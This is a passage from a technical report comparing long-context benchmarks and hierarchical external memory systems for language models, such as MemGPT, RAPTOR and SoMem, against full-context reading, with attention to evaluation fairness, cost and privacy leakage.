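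Differences in testing may also explain part of the gap between GPT-5.5 and the Claude models. GPT-5.5's figures come from OpenAI, while Anthropic tested its own models with two changes. When no node fits the question, Anthropic gives full marks for an empty answer, where the published formula gives zero. It also reworded the search prompt to make clear that the model should list only the nodes exactly a given number of steps away, not those along the route. Both changes correct ambiguities, but they would tend to raise the Claude scores. They are much less likely to explain why GPT-5.5's own scores fell so far between the two lengths.

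The longest GraphWalks problems slightly exceed a million tokens, which is more than Anthropic's public interface accepts. Customers are more likely to run into the weakness when a question requires several connected facts. To find out when a contract ends, for example, a model may have to read the original term, find an amendment that replaces it, and notice that a later letter postponed the amendment.

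### What the newest tests leave out

The contract question is harder than GraphWalks in one respect, because the amendment and the letter might describe the same term in different words. In GraphWalks, a node has exactly the same name wherever it appears, and in MRCR the final question names the kind of writing that the user asked for earlier, so a model can do much of both tasks by matching text. NoLiMa and a report by Chroma found that longer inputs lowered accuracy more when the question and the needle had less in common, but both tested models from 2025 and earlier. High scores on MRCR don't show that newer models have overcome this problem.

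Some recent long-context results come from tests that have no needle at all. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, the long-context section covers only ProgramBench. The model gets a compiled program and its documentation, and has to write code that behaves in the same way. It works in five rounds, each with a fresh budget of up to a million tokens. These are the percentages of hidden checks that the resulting code passed:

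| Model | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 83% | 93% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 84% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | 90% |

Anthropic argues that ProgramBench is a strong measure of long-context coding because it is close to what people use the models for. That makes it worth reporting, but it reveals little about missed facts. A model can fail a check because it wrote bad code as easily as because it forgot a detail, and it can often look up what it forgot. Opus 4.8 finished only 3 points behind Mythos 5 on ProgramBench, compared with 14 points behind on the parents task at a million tokens. Either the difference in retrieval matters little for this kind of work, or the test can't detect it.

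Combined scores have a similar limitation, because models with the same total can have very different results on any one test. The independent testing company Artificial Analysis includes a long-context test, AA-LCR, among the nine tests in its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports an index score of 61 for the model, but that total doesn't show how well the model did on AA-LCR.

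Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since publishing their MRCR and GraphWalks scores. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports better results on demanding tasks from fewer output tokens. These general improvements may or may not carry over to long inputs. GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol shows how quickly a score can go out of date, so it would be unwise to treat the 79.4 on GraphWalks as a lasting limit.

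Developers don't always let a model's million-token window fill up. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on BrowseComp, which asks a model to find obscure information on the web, it allowed up to 10 million tokens of work per question. To fit this into the window, it used compaction, which replaces earlier text with a summary, triggered at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the window. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose that threshold for accuracy, cost or speed. For DRACO, a test of writing research reports, it let the model use up to 980,000 tokens without compaction, because summarising did not help significantly.

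## How does hierarchical external memory work?

Hierarchical external memory builds on flat retrieval, which searches the stored pieces of a text only once. It adds shorter versions of the text, such as summaries or topic notes, that help a model find the parts it needs.

### What flat retrieval lacks

Most flat systems use an embedding model to compare the meaning of the question with that of each piece of text, or chunk, and return the closest matches. Because they score each chunk separately, the results often resemble the question but don't fit together, as *Bridge-RAG* (2026) notes.

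In *RAPTOR*, Sarthi, Abdullah and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a 1,500-word version of Cinderella. They asked GPT-4 how Cinderella finds a happy ending and told it to use only the retrieved text. Flat retrieval returned passages about her dress, the ball and the clock striking eleven, and GPT-4 replied that the text did not include the ending. When the retrieved text included summaries of larger parts of the story, GPT-4 explained that the Prince found the owner of the lost slipper. This is one hand-picked example, and a story this short would easily fit into a prompt, but searching a whole book could go wrong in the same way.

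Flat retrieval can also miss links between chunks. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about "all types of leave" when the rules on annual, sick and home leave are under separate headings. A search may return one set of rules and miss the others. A common fix is to add neighbouring chunks from the same section, but this does not bring in the other sections.

Sometimes the question barely resembles the text that answers it. In the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) describes a user who asks "Why did that crash?" The answer is in a crash log from two sessions earlier, but other sentences may be much closer to the question in meaning.

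These weaknesses matter less when the answer is a single fact. According to *Conversation-as-Data RAG* (2026), earlier comparisons of flat retrieval with systems that link text in a graph had mixed results. The links helped more with questions that required combining facts or concerned a whole collection than with simple lookups. A standard needle question is a simple lookup, so flat retrieval may be enough.

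### MemGPT

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, built a system in which the model manages its own memory. It divides text among five places:

| Place | In the prompt? | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | yes | how the memory works and which functions the model can call |
| Working context | yes | key facts, such as a user's preferences, which the model can edit |
| Message queue | yes | recent messages, with a summary of older ones at the front |
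| Recall storage | no | every message in full |
| Archival storage | no | documents and notes of any length |

The first three make up the main context. The model moves text in and out of it by writing function calls, which are short structured commands that a program carries out. The process works like this:

1. When a message arrives, the program adds it to the queue and saves a copy in recall storage. It saves the model's output there too.
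2. When the prompt reaches a set share of the context window, such as 70%, the program inserts a warning. The model can then copy important facts from the queue into working context or archival storage.
3. When the window is full, the program removes a batch of messages, for example half a window's worth. It replaces the old summary with a new one that covers these messages as well.
4. The removed messages remain in recall storage. If the model searches for them, the program adds the results to the end of the queue, one page at a time so that they don't overflow the window.
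5. After a function call, the model can ask to continue instead of waiting for the next message. This lets it turn to another page of results or use one result to look up another.

In an example chat from the paper, two people plan a surfing lesson at Pacifica. If the message naming Pacifica has left the queue and the summary mentions only surfing, the model has to search recall storage to find out which beach they chose.

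Packer and colleagues tested this kind of recall with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 92.5% correctly with MemGPT, compared with 32.1% when it had only a summary of the sessions. They did not test GPT-4 with the full sessions in its context window, although the sessions would probably have fit. Each session had about a dozen messages, and the researchers estimated that the window of about 8,000 tokens could hold 140 messages. The result is good evidence that searching the original messages works better than relying on a summary alone, but it doesn't show that external memory works better than reading all the sessions in full.

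MemGPT also did well when it had to follow a chain of random strings, in which each lookup gave the key for the next. With GPT-4, its accuracy stayed the same for chains of up to four links, while GPT-4 alone scored zero by the third link. With GPT-4 Turbo, MemGPT's accuracy began to fall at two links because the model made too few lookups.

A similar problem appeared when MemGPT searched Wikipedia for answers to 50 questions. The document with the answer was often not among the first dozen results. MemGPT could page through more results to find it, but often stopped before reaching the end.

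### The comparison with virtual memory

Packer and colleagues call their method virtual context management, after virtual memory in operating systems. A computer can run programs that need more memory than it has because the operating system moves blocks of data, called pages, between fast memory and disk. When a program needs a page that is on disk, a page fault occurs, and the operating system pauses the program while it loads the page. In virtual context management, the context window corresponds to fast memory and the external store corresponds to disk.

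*The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) takes the comparison further with Pichay, a program that sits between the coding assistant Claude Code and the model. Pichay removes the results of old tool calls, such as the contents of files the model has read. It replaces each file with a short note containing the file's name and size and an instruction to read it again if necessary. If the model does so, Pichay counts a page fault and stops removing that file unless its contents change.

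The comparison with computer memory is inexact in several ways. A computer detects every page fault because a program can't proceed without the missing data, but a model can answer fluently without the missing fact. As *ClawVM* (2026) points out, the surrounding software can't detect the gap unless its developers add a check. Mason tested Pichay-style removal on 18 sessions, and AI judges rated the answers about as good overall as those given with the full text. But two answers were empty because the user's next message referred to something no longer in the prompt.

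A computer also finds each page by an exact address and gets back an exact copy. Pichay can do nearly the same with files, because they have names. But "the allergy she mentioned last spring" has no address, so the system has to search for it and can return the wrong passage. If a system keeps only a summary of some text, it can't restore the original.

A computer also does no extra work to keep a page in memory, whereas a language model has to process its whole prompt again at every turn, although providers charge less for cached text. Mason calculates that keeping a 5,000-token file in the prompt for 20 turns means processing 100,000 tokens, while reading it again once means processing only 5,000. This favours removing text early, but Mason adds that a request for a missing file requires an extra pass through the entire prompt. If the prompt already holds 100,000 tokens, that pass alone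 would cancel the saving.

Programs generally don't release pages on their own, so an operating system has to predict which ones they still need. Pichay has an advantage here because it gives the model a function to indicate that it has finished with a file.

Mason first tested Pichay on recordings of 29 sessions. Across 1,393,000 simulated removals, the model later requested the removed content only 354 times, or 0.0254%. The rate in live use is probably much higher, because in the recordings the model presumably still had the text in its prompt and had little need to request it again. In an ordinary live session, Pichay removed four files and the model requested one of them again. An unusually demanding session of 681 turns had 680 removals and 659 page faults, which are requests for removed content. The model needed more files at once than Pichay would keep, so Pichay repeatedly removed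 files that the model then had to reload.

### Extraction, coarsening and traversal

Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents*, describe eleven memory systems in terms of three operations:

- *Extraction* turns raw text into basic units, such as chunks, messages or single facts.
- *Coarsening* sorts the units into groups and gives each group a representative, such as a summary or a label. A system can repeat this on the representatives to build higher levels.
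- *Traversal* takes a question and a token budget, and selects units whose total length is within the budget.

Coarsening loses information. Let Q be the question, V₀ the basic units, and V₁ and V₂ the levels above them. If a system writes its summaries before it knows the question, then

I(Q; V₀) ≥ I(Q; V₁) ≥ I(Q; V₂),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can make a fact easier to find, but it can't add evidence that the text below it lacks. Extraction sets the limit for the whole system, because a fact that it drops is missing from every level.

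Representatives vary in how much they preserve. Talebirad and colleagues call this self-sufficiency and define it as

I(group; representative) / H(group),

where H(group) is the total information in the group. A detailed summary scores close to 1 and a label such as "Travel" close to 0. They argue that this should determine how a system searches. Detailed summaries can answer some questions directly, so it makes sense to search every level at once. Labels only indicate where to look, so the system should start at the top, choose the most promising groups and search inside them. Talebirad and colleagues consider the existing evidence consistent with this advice, but the controlled comparison that would test it has yet to be done.

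Searching from the top level down takes much less computation than checking every stored episode. *H-Mem+* (2026) describes an earlier system, H-Mem, with about a million stored episodes under each of its top-level subjects. If the search keeps the ten best groups at each level, it makes about 3,000 comparisons plus one for each subject, instead of about a million for each subject.

A search that picks the wrong branch early can miss the information it is looking for. *PaperRouter-Agent* (2026) describes a system that files research papers in nested folders. The system reduces this risk by keeping every branch that scores close to the best one. This helps if the right branch scores nearly as well as the wrong one, but not if the right branch's label gives no hint of its contents.

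### RAPTOR's tree of summaries

RAPTOR builds its hierarchy from the bottom up. It cuts a document into chunks of about 100 tokens without splitting sentences. It then uses embeddings to group chunks with similar meanings, even if they are far apart in the text. A chunk can belong to several groups. GPT-3.5-Turbo summarises each group, and RAPTOR then groups and summarises the summaries until no further grouping is possible. On average, a summary has 131 tokens and covers 6.7 pieces of text from the level below.

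Sarthi and colleagues compared two ways to search the tree on 20 documents. One worked down from the top, selecting a fixed number of passages at each level. The other, called the collapsed tree, searched all the summaries and original chunks together until it had collected a set number of tokens. The collapsed tree did better, probably because it could return mostly summaries for a broad question and mostly original text for a narrow one. RAPTOR therefore uses its hierarchy mainly to add summaries to the passages it searches.

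Adding the summaries helped slightly when the search method, the small reader and the number of tokens were kept the same. Accuracy rose from 54.9% to 56.6% on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens, and the F1 score on questions about research papers rose from 36.2 to 36.7. The abstract reports a 20-point gain on QuALITY, but in that comparison RAPTOR used GPT-4 and the earlier system used a weaker reader. With GPT-3 as the reader, RAPTOR beat flat retrieval by 2 points.

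Sarthi and colleagues also report that, for one story, accuracy rose from 57.9% with the original chunks alone to 73.7% with all three levels. Those percentages match 11 and 14 correct answers out of 19, so the gain probably came from three questions.

### SoMem's topic documents

SoMem, which Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, introduced in November 2026, lets the model decide how to group information and revise the groups later. It stores two main kinds of text:

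- *Source records* are the original messages. The system adds new ones but never changes old ones.
- *Topic documents* are notes that the model writes about a person, project or other subject. The model can edit, split or combine them.

In one example, a topic document on work history states that someone joined company A in May and moved to company B in August to work on a project called Orion. Each statement has a footnote with its date and source record, and the paragraph links to another document about Orion. If a later message corrects the August date, the model can rewrite the work history document, and the original message remains available.

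A program checks each edit and rejects any that changes a source record or contains a broken link. After accepting an edit, it rebuilds three other views of the notes: a timeline, an index of links between paragraphs, and a list of the newest paragraphs. Because the program derives these views from the topic documents, the model has to make each correction only once.

When a question arrives, the model gets the newest paragraphs, a list of files, and a short document called Core, which contains lasting preferences and background. It can then search by exact words or by meaning, read files, and follow footnotes to the original messages. It can also search the source records directly to find messages that no topic document mentions.

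SoMem outscored full-context reading on three tests of conversational memory. On one of them, LoCoMo, blocking access to the source records lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, while blocking access to the topic documents lowered it by 2.9, which suggests that the source records matter more. Fu and colleagues did not rebuild the memory for each condition, so a system designed to work without one of these parts might lose less accuracy.

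SoMem only partly fits the scheme of Talebirad and colleagues. Its messages are the basic units, its topic documents represent groups of messages, and the model's searches serve as the traversal. But their theory assumes a fixed hierarchy, and SoMem keeps revising its hierarchy.

### A worked token budget

Suppose a user has a chat history of 1,000,000 tokens. A memory system cuts it into 2,000 chunks of 500 tokens and sorts them into 100 groups of 20. It writes a 200-token summary of each group. To answer a question, the model reads all 100 summaries and opens the three groups that look most relevant:

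- 100 summaries × 200 tokens = 20,000 tokens
- 3 groups × 20 chunks × 500 tokens = 30,000 tokens

The total is 50,000 tokens, or 5% of the history.

Suppose one group is mostly about planning a holiday in Portugal, but in one message the user mentions that penicillin gives her daughter a rash. The summary has about 150 words to cover 7,500, so it describes the flights, the hotel and the budget but leaves out the rash. Months later, the user asks which antibiotic her daughter should avoid. The model opens the groups about a doctor's visit, a dental operation and a school health form. None of them contains the needle, so the model can't find it however well it reads them.

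The chance of reaching a needle this way is

s × p + (1 − s) × q,

where s is the chance that the summary includes a useful clue, p is the chance that the model opens the group if it does, and q is the chance that it opens the group anyway. As an illustration, let s be 0.9 and p be 0.95. If the model opens the group by luck when there is no clue, q is 3 in 100. The needle then reaches the reader about 86% of the time. If an answer requires two such facts from different groups, and the chances are independent, both arrive only about 74% of the time.

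Longer summaries would leave out less, but the model would have more to read. RAPTOR's summaries are on average 28% as long as the text they cover, compared with 2% in this example. Another option is to add a level of ten broader summaries, also of 200 tokens each, and open three of those first. The table compares how much reading each option requires.

| Design | Summaries read | Original text read | Total |
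|---|---|---|---|
| 100 summaries of 200 tokens | 20,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 |
| Ten broader summaries above them | 8,000 | 30,000 | 38,000 |
| 100 summaries at RAPTOR's compression | 280,000 | 30,000 | 310,000 |

The extra level saves 12,000 tokens but adds another step where the search can fail. Two summaries would now have to contain a clue to the mention of penicillin, and the second is a summary of summaries.

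Opening more groups also helps, but each one adds 10,000 tokens. To be certain of finding the needle, the model would have to open all 100, which together with the summaries would take more tokens than reading the history directly.

A safeguard that takes fewer resources is to give the model a second way to find the original text. MemGPT and SoMem both let the model search every stored message, whatever the summaries contain. A keyword search for "antibiotic" would miss "penicillin", but a search by meaning might find it. Talebirad and colleagues suggest grouping the same units in more than one way, for example by subject and by date, so a fact lost in one grouping may still appear in another.

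The 50,000-token figure also excludes the tokens used to build the memory. A model has to read the whole history to write the summaries, so for a single question it would be cheaper to put the history directly into the prompt, and the memory saves money only from the second question onward. In SoMem's LoCoMo experiment, building the memory accounted for about $119 of the estimated $230 total, even though the system then answered 1,540 questions.

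### What changes for the reader

If the search succeeds, the reader has much less text to look through and fewer distractors. In the simple model of attention described earlier, a needle with a lead of 10 would get about 31% of the weight among 50,000 rival tokens, compared with 2% among a million. The real improvement is probably smaller, because the groups the model opens are likely to include the strongest distractors.

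External memory does not always shorten the prompt. SoMem's final prompt on LoCoMo averaged about 18,600 tokens, including instructions, tool definitions and earlier search results. Du reports that a LoCoMo conversation is 9,000 to 16,000 tokens long. If the conversations Fu and colleagues used were also that long, SoMem's advantage there can't have come from giving the model less text. It may have come from better organisation or from being able to search several times.

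In return, the system has to make decisions that full-context reading doesn't require, such as how to divide the text, what each summary should include, when to revise it, which groups to open and when to stop searching. Developers can settle some of these with fixed rules, such as writing a summary after a certain number of messages. MemGPT and SoMem leave many of them to the model, and Du describes newer systems that train a model to make them. Software can catch only some of the mistakes. SoMem's program can confirm that a footnote leads to a real message, but not that the note is accurate or includes everything needed to answer a later question.

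## Does external memory find facts that a larger window misses?

The answer depends mostly on how long the history is. When a conversation fits easily into the prompt, most memory systems answer fewer questions correctly than the same model reading everything. At around 100,000 tokens, several memory systems score higher overall, but two studies from November 2026 disagree about whether memory is better at finding single facts. When a history no longer fits in the window, memory has a clear advantage because full-context reading leaves out most of the text.

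### The three benchmarks

Most comparisons use three sets of questions about long conversations. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues, 2025) introduced the newest, BEAM, and listed the approximate lengths of the other two.

| Benchmark | Tokens in each history | Questions | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | about 10,000 | 1,540 | single facts, combined facts, dates, inferences |
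| LongMemEval-S | about 115,000 | 500 | facts from one or several sessions, preferences, dates, updated facts |
| BEAM | 128,000 to 10 million | 2,000 | ten abilities, including finding facts, ordering events and resolving contradictions |

LoCoMo's 1,540 questions cover only ten conversations, whereas each LongMemEval-S question has its own history. More than half of the 1,540 ask for a single fact, so they resemble needle tests. LoCoMo also has trick questions beyond these 1,540, but researchers often leave them out.

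Tavakoli and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks made long histories by joining short, unrelated sessions, which are easy to tell apart. To avoid this, they had language models write each BEAM conversation from a plan with a continuous storyline. BEAM has 100 conversations in four sizes. The smallest size is usually called BEAM-100K, although its histories have about 128,000 tokens. Each conversation has two human-checked questions for each of the ten abilities.

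For all three benchmarks, recent studies use a language model to judge each answer against a reference. On BEAM, the reference is a list of separate points, and the judge scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1. The main score is the average. Some studies also report a pass rate, the share of questions that score at least 0.5.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a fair test of external memory, the same reader must answer with and without the memory. When it answers without memory, its prompt must contain the whole history. The same judge must grade both sets of answers under the same instructions.

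Changing the judge or the model can affect scores more than adding memory does. When Fu and colleagues tested SoMem on BEAM histories of a million tokens, its pass rate was 69.3% with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and 84.1% with GPT-6 Sol. On LongMemEval-S, SoMem scored 76.5% when GPT-6 Luna built the memory and answered the questions, and 90.2% when DeepSeek V4 Flash did both.

A memory system's results also depend on how it is set up. Fu and colleagues report that LightMem, which extracts facts from conversations, scored 74.5% on LongMemEval-S. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that LightMem scored 5.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the same as the model scored with no memory. Different reader models can hardly explain a gap of 69 points. LightMem probably wasn't working as intended in the second study, so its low score there is poor evidence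 against it.

Many published scores come from the system's own developers. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) note in *HEAMS* that developers evaluate their systems on different benchmarks and under different conditions. A developer's claim that memory beats full-context reading even on short histories therefore needs checking against studies that tested both under the same conditions.

### SoMem and full-context reading

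Fu and colleagues built SoMem, so they had a stake in the result, but their comparison nearly meets the three conditions. GPT-6 Luna built every memory and answered every question, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. For full-context reading, GPT-6 Luna received the complete history without search tools. In every setup, it answered without reasoning at length first.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, and the average score out of 100 on BEAM-100K.

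| Method | Kind of memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-context reading | none | 84.22 | 65.80 | 50.92 |
| SoMem | hierarchical | 88.96 | 76.50 | 54.02 |
| MemoryOS | hierarchical | 56.23 | 53.00 | 47.96 |
| Mem0 | flat | 80.32 | 72.80 | 49.00 |
| LightMem | flat | 77.99 | 74.50 | 43.54 |
| A-Mem | linked notes | 60.06 | 62.80 | 50.51 |
| E-mem | selected episodes | 86.30 | 65.20 | 43.36 |
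| Nemori | selected experiences | 72.53 | 66.40 | 47.96 |

On LoCoMo, where the histories are short, full-context reading beat five of the seven memory systems. It beat six of the seven on BEAM-100K, but only three on LongMemEval-S. SoMem was the only system that beat full-context reading on all three benchmarks.

SoMem and MemoryOS are the two clearly hierarchical systems. MemoryOS moves information through short-, mid- and long-term tiers. SoMem ranked first and MemoryOS ranked last on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval-S, so knowing that a system is hierarchical doesn't help much in predicting how well it will do.

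SoMem's overall lead on LoCoMo was nearly 5 points, or 73 questions, but very little of it came from finding single facts:

| Question type | Questions | Full context | SoMem | Extra correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | 841 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 3 |
| Several facts | 282 | 80.9% | 83.3% | 7 |
| Dates and times | 321 | 72.6% | 88.2% | 50 |
| Inference | 96 | 45.8% | 59.4% | 13 |

Most of the gain came from questions about time, and that gain may be specific to GPT-6 Luna. In a smaller test on 100 of the questions, Fu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna as the reader. It answered 19 of the 21 time questions correctly with the full conversation and all 21 with SoMem. Across all 100 questions, it answered 89 correctly with the full conversation and 94 with SoMem. It got six questions right only with SoMem and one only with the full conversation, which is too small a difference to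 be sure of.

On the same 100 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 89 correctly when it read everything, 64 when a single keyword search supplied the text, and 52 when a single search by meaning supplied it. On these short conversations, simple flat retrieval was therefore much less accurate than reading everything.

On BEAM-100K, full-context reading was better than the memory systems at finding facts. It scored 82.9 on questions that ask for specific details, compared with 76.8 for A-Mem, the best memory system on these questions, and 73.7 for SoMem. But SoMem scored higher than full-context reading by about 12 points on questions about time, 10 on putting events in order, and 17 on following the user's earlier instructions.

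On LongMemEval-S, when the user had stated a fact in a single session, the memory system SoMem answered 69 of 70 questions correctly and full-context reading answered 63. SoMem was also more accurate on questions about time, at 73.3% against 42.1%. But full-context reading did much better when a fact had changed during the history, at 92.3% against 77.6%. Reading the sessions in order may make it easier to see which version came last.

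SoMem also had more chances to get an answer right. On LoCoMo, its reader made nearly five calls per question on average, while the full-context reader made one. In the 100-question sample used to test different levels of reasoning, GPT-6 Luna processed about 77,000 input tokens per question across its calls, several times the length of the conversation. A fairer test would let the full-context reader check its first answer against the text or reason before answering. In the tests by Li and colleagues, reasoning made accuracy more even across positions.

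### When the history is cut to fit

Goel and colleagues, most of them at the Mila research institute in Quebec, used funding from the software organisation Mozilla to compare memory systems. They used GPT-5.6 Luna, without extended reasoning, to answer the questions and GPT-4o-mini to grade the answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, which for BEAM is the pass rate.

| System | Kind of memory | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S | BEAM-100K | BEAM-500K | BEAM-1M |
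|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History in the prompt | none | 93.8 | 51.0 | 50.8 | 31.4 | 29.9 |
| Letta | hierarchical | 74.2 | 54.6 | 51.5 | 43.9 | 45.9 |
| Mem0 | flat | 81.2 | 71.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 44.9 |
| MilaMem | flat | 81.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 52.6 | 57.3 |
| HippoRAG 2 | linked passages | 89.4 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 58.7 | 59.7 |

Letta is the successor to MemGPT. MilaMem, which the researchers built, stores messages as written and searches them by words and meaning. HippoRAG 2 uses a graph of facts to find original passages.

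On LoCoMo, putting the history in the prompt beat every memory system, including on questions about single facts. This is good evidence against a general claim that memory systems do better on short histories. The judge was lenient (it accepted a date within 14 days of the right one, for example), but equally so for every system.

On the two longest sets, BEAM-500K and BEAM-1M, the version without memory kept only the most recent messages that fitted a fixed token budget. Its prompts averaged about 122,000 tokens on both sets, so it saw roughly a quarter of the shorter histories and an eighth of the longer ones. Its score of about 30% therefore measures the effect of discarding old messages and doesn't show that full-context reading collapses. A model with a million-token window could have read all of the BEAM-500K histories.

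Cutting the text also creates a position effect unrelated to attention, because it removes every fact that appears before the last 120,000 tokens. At a million tokens, accuracy on questions about updated facts was 2.9% with the cut prompt and 64.3% with HippoRAG 2.

Goel and colleagues report a result that seems to conflict with this explanation. At a million tokens, the shortened prompt still contained at least one relevant piece of evidence for 89% of the questions they could check. But many BEAM questions need several pieces, and the measure counts finding just one as a success. The researchers also warn against comparing the figure between systems, because the systems return pieces of different sizes.

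Prompts on LoCoMo averaged 98,000 tokens, although the conversations are only about 10,000 tokens long. Labels attached to each message probably account for much of the difference. MilaMem returned at most ten messages per question, yet its prompts were about 2,000 tokens longer than those with no memory. That is about 200 tokens per message, and messages in LoCoMo are much shorter than that. The reader did best on LoCoMo despite the extra text.

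In another test, STALE, the prompts averaged 238,000 tokens, which seems to exceed the budget. This is probably because the reader answered three questions in a row without clearing its earlier prompts. If each question added another copy of a 119,000-token history, the three prompts would average 238,000 tokens.

### Two studies, the same 40 questions

Both studies used the 40 BEAM-100K questions about specific details. In the tests by Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 16 of them with the history in the prompt, while HippoRAG 2 passed 36. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna passed 35 with the full history, while SoMem passed 32. The first result suggests that memory finds many facts that full-context reading misses, but memory had no such advantage in the second.

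The newer reader is one possible reason. OpenAI's larger models scored much higher on MRCR at long inputs over the same change of generation, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, and the smaller Luna models may have improved similarly.

The prompts also differed. In the study by Goel and colleagues, labels and other additions would have used up part of the fixed budget and may have pushed out some of the oldest messages. But at this length the prompt still contained at least one piece of evidence for 93% of the questions they could check, so missing text is unlikely to explain all 24 failures unless many questions needed more than one message. Clutter may also have made the facts harder to find.

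LongMemEval-S shows the same pattern. On the 70 questions about a fact from one session, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 46 correctly with the history in its prompt and 69 with HippoRAG 2. In the other study, GPT-6 Luna answered 63 correctly with the full history. Memory helped both models on these questions, but GPT-6 Luna had only seven misses to correct.

Neither study tested any of the strongest models of late 2026 with its full window, so it is risky to apply either result to them. If Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra misses few single facts at 100,000 tokens, external memory can't recover many more at that length, though it could still help with questions about dates or with much longer histories.

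### Time and privacy

Memory moves much of the work from answering questions to storing the history. Goel and colleagues measured the total running time, including the time to build each memory, and divided it by the number of questions. On LongMemEval-S, the average was under 3 seconds per question with the history in the prompt, 106 for Letta, 571 for MilaMem, 813 for Mem0 and 1,533 for HippoRAG 2.

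The 25 minutes for HippoRAG 2 includes building its memory, so a user wouldn't wait that long for each reply. Every LongMemEval question has a separate history, so the systems had to build a new memory for each one. On LoCoMo, where about 150 questions share each conversation, HippoRAG 2 took 4.3 seconds per question and full-context reading took 2.3. Memory is slow to set up, but it can be only about two seconds slower per question than full-context reading when a user asks many questions about the same history.

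Both approaches leaked private information. In 729 tasks, the reader had to write a message for a particular recipient, using a store that also held details the recipient should not see. With the whole store in the prompt, 69% of the messages revealed at least one such detail. The rate was 72% for HippoRAG 2, 69% for Mem0, 62% for Letta and 58% for MilaMem. Adding a filter that checked each memory before passing it to the reader lowered MilaMem's rate to 32%, but also lowered the share of its messages that were helpful from 75% to 70%.

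A program can apply such a filter to a separate store and, at least in principle, delete facts from it. When users asked the systems to forget a fact, MilaMem stopped revealing it in 47% of cases and Letta in 19%, while the other systems never succeeded.

### Histories of up to ten million tokens

In an earlier study, Tavakoli and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025 to compare full-context reading, flat retrieval and their own system, LIGHT. Flat retrieval gave the answering model the five exchanges most similar to the question. LIGHT added the latest messages and running notes, which a model shortened whenever they exceeded 30,000 tokens. LIGHT is a simple form of hierarchical memory because the notes summarise the original messages and the system can search both.

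The table gives average scores out of 100 for two of the four readers.

| History | Llama 4 Maverick: full | Flat | LIGHT | Gemini 2.0 Flash: full | Flat | LIGHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100K | 24.0 | 32.3 | 35.8 | 24.2 | 28.0 | 29.4 |
| 500K | 28.3 | 33.0 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 | 29.2 |
| 1M | 25.9 | 30.7 | 33.6 | 19.9 | 27.1 | 28.4 |
| 10M | 10.4 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 12.2 | 21.6 | 19.2 |

At 10 million tokens, none of the readers could process the whole history, so the full-context version was given only the most recent part. The results up to a million tokens are a better test for these two readers. Both forms of memory beat full-context reading at all three lengths in that range.

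However, the averages hide a difference between the models on questions that ask for specific details. At a million tokens, memory helped the weaker model, GPT-4.1 nano, but not Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-4.1 nano scored 15.3 with the full history and 39.9 with flat retrieval. Maverick scored 48.9 with the full history, 47.4 with LIGHT and 43.1 with flat retrieval, and it also did better with the full history than with flat retrieval at every shorter length tested.

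Llama averaged lower with the full history largely because it did worse on abstention, which means declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer. At a million tokens, it scored 22.1 on abstention with the full history and 74.2 with flat retrieval. Without those questions, flat retrieval loses its advantage, averaging 25.9 compared with 26.3 for the full history. LIGHT still leads with 32.5, mainly because it did better on updated facts, summaries, and questions that combine several facts.

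Declining to answer is useful, but a model can decline more often simply because it has less text. If the search missed the passage, the model may say it doesn't know, which counts as a success on an abstention question.

Five exchanges may also have been too few for flat retrieval. When Tavakoli and colleagues raised the number retrieved from 5 to 15, performance improved by 6% to 11%, depending on the length. It fell slightly when they retrieved 20. LIGHT's lead might therefore be smaller if flat retrieval were better tuned.

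### Facts that change

Sometimes a model finds a fact but uses an old version of it. Suppose a research team decides how many outside workers to hire based on how many documents it has to label. If the number of documents later changes, the number of workers should change too, even if nobody says so. A search for "outside workers" would find only the original number of workers.

Fan and colleagues built a system called StateMem to deal with this. It turns each message into short statements, records which statements depend on others, and marks old ones as replaced. When a statement changes, a program flags the statements that depend on it as possibly out of date. StateMem is closer to a list of linked facts than to a hierarchy, since it has no summaries above the original records.

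On LongMemEval, StateMem roughly matched full-context reading. It scored 0.656 against 0.666 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the reader, a difference of five questions out of 500, and 0.580 against 0.550 with the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B. On LoCoMo, it scored about the same as full-context reading with DeepSeek (0.592 against 0.587) and lower with Qwen (0.566 against 0.612). Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of 0.01 or less mean little.

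As with SoMem, StateMem helped mainly on questions about time. DeepSeek answered 62.4% of those correctly with StateMem and 39.1% with the full history. The overall scores were about equal, so DeepSeek must have done better with the full history on the other questions as a group.

A separate experiment suggests how much good selection could help. Fan and colleagues gave DeepSeek only the sessions that contained the evidence for 306 questions about several sessions, dates or updated facts. It failed 36 (12%). A perfect search would therefore leave some errors, but far fewer than the full history produced on questions about time.

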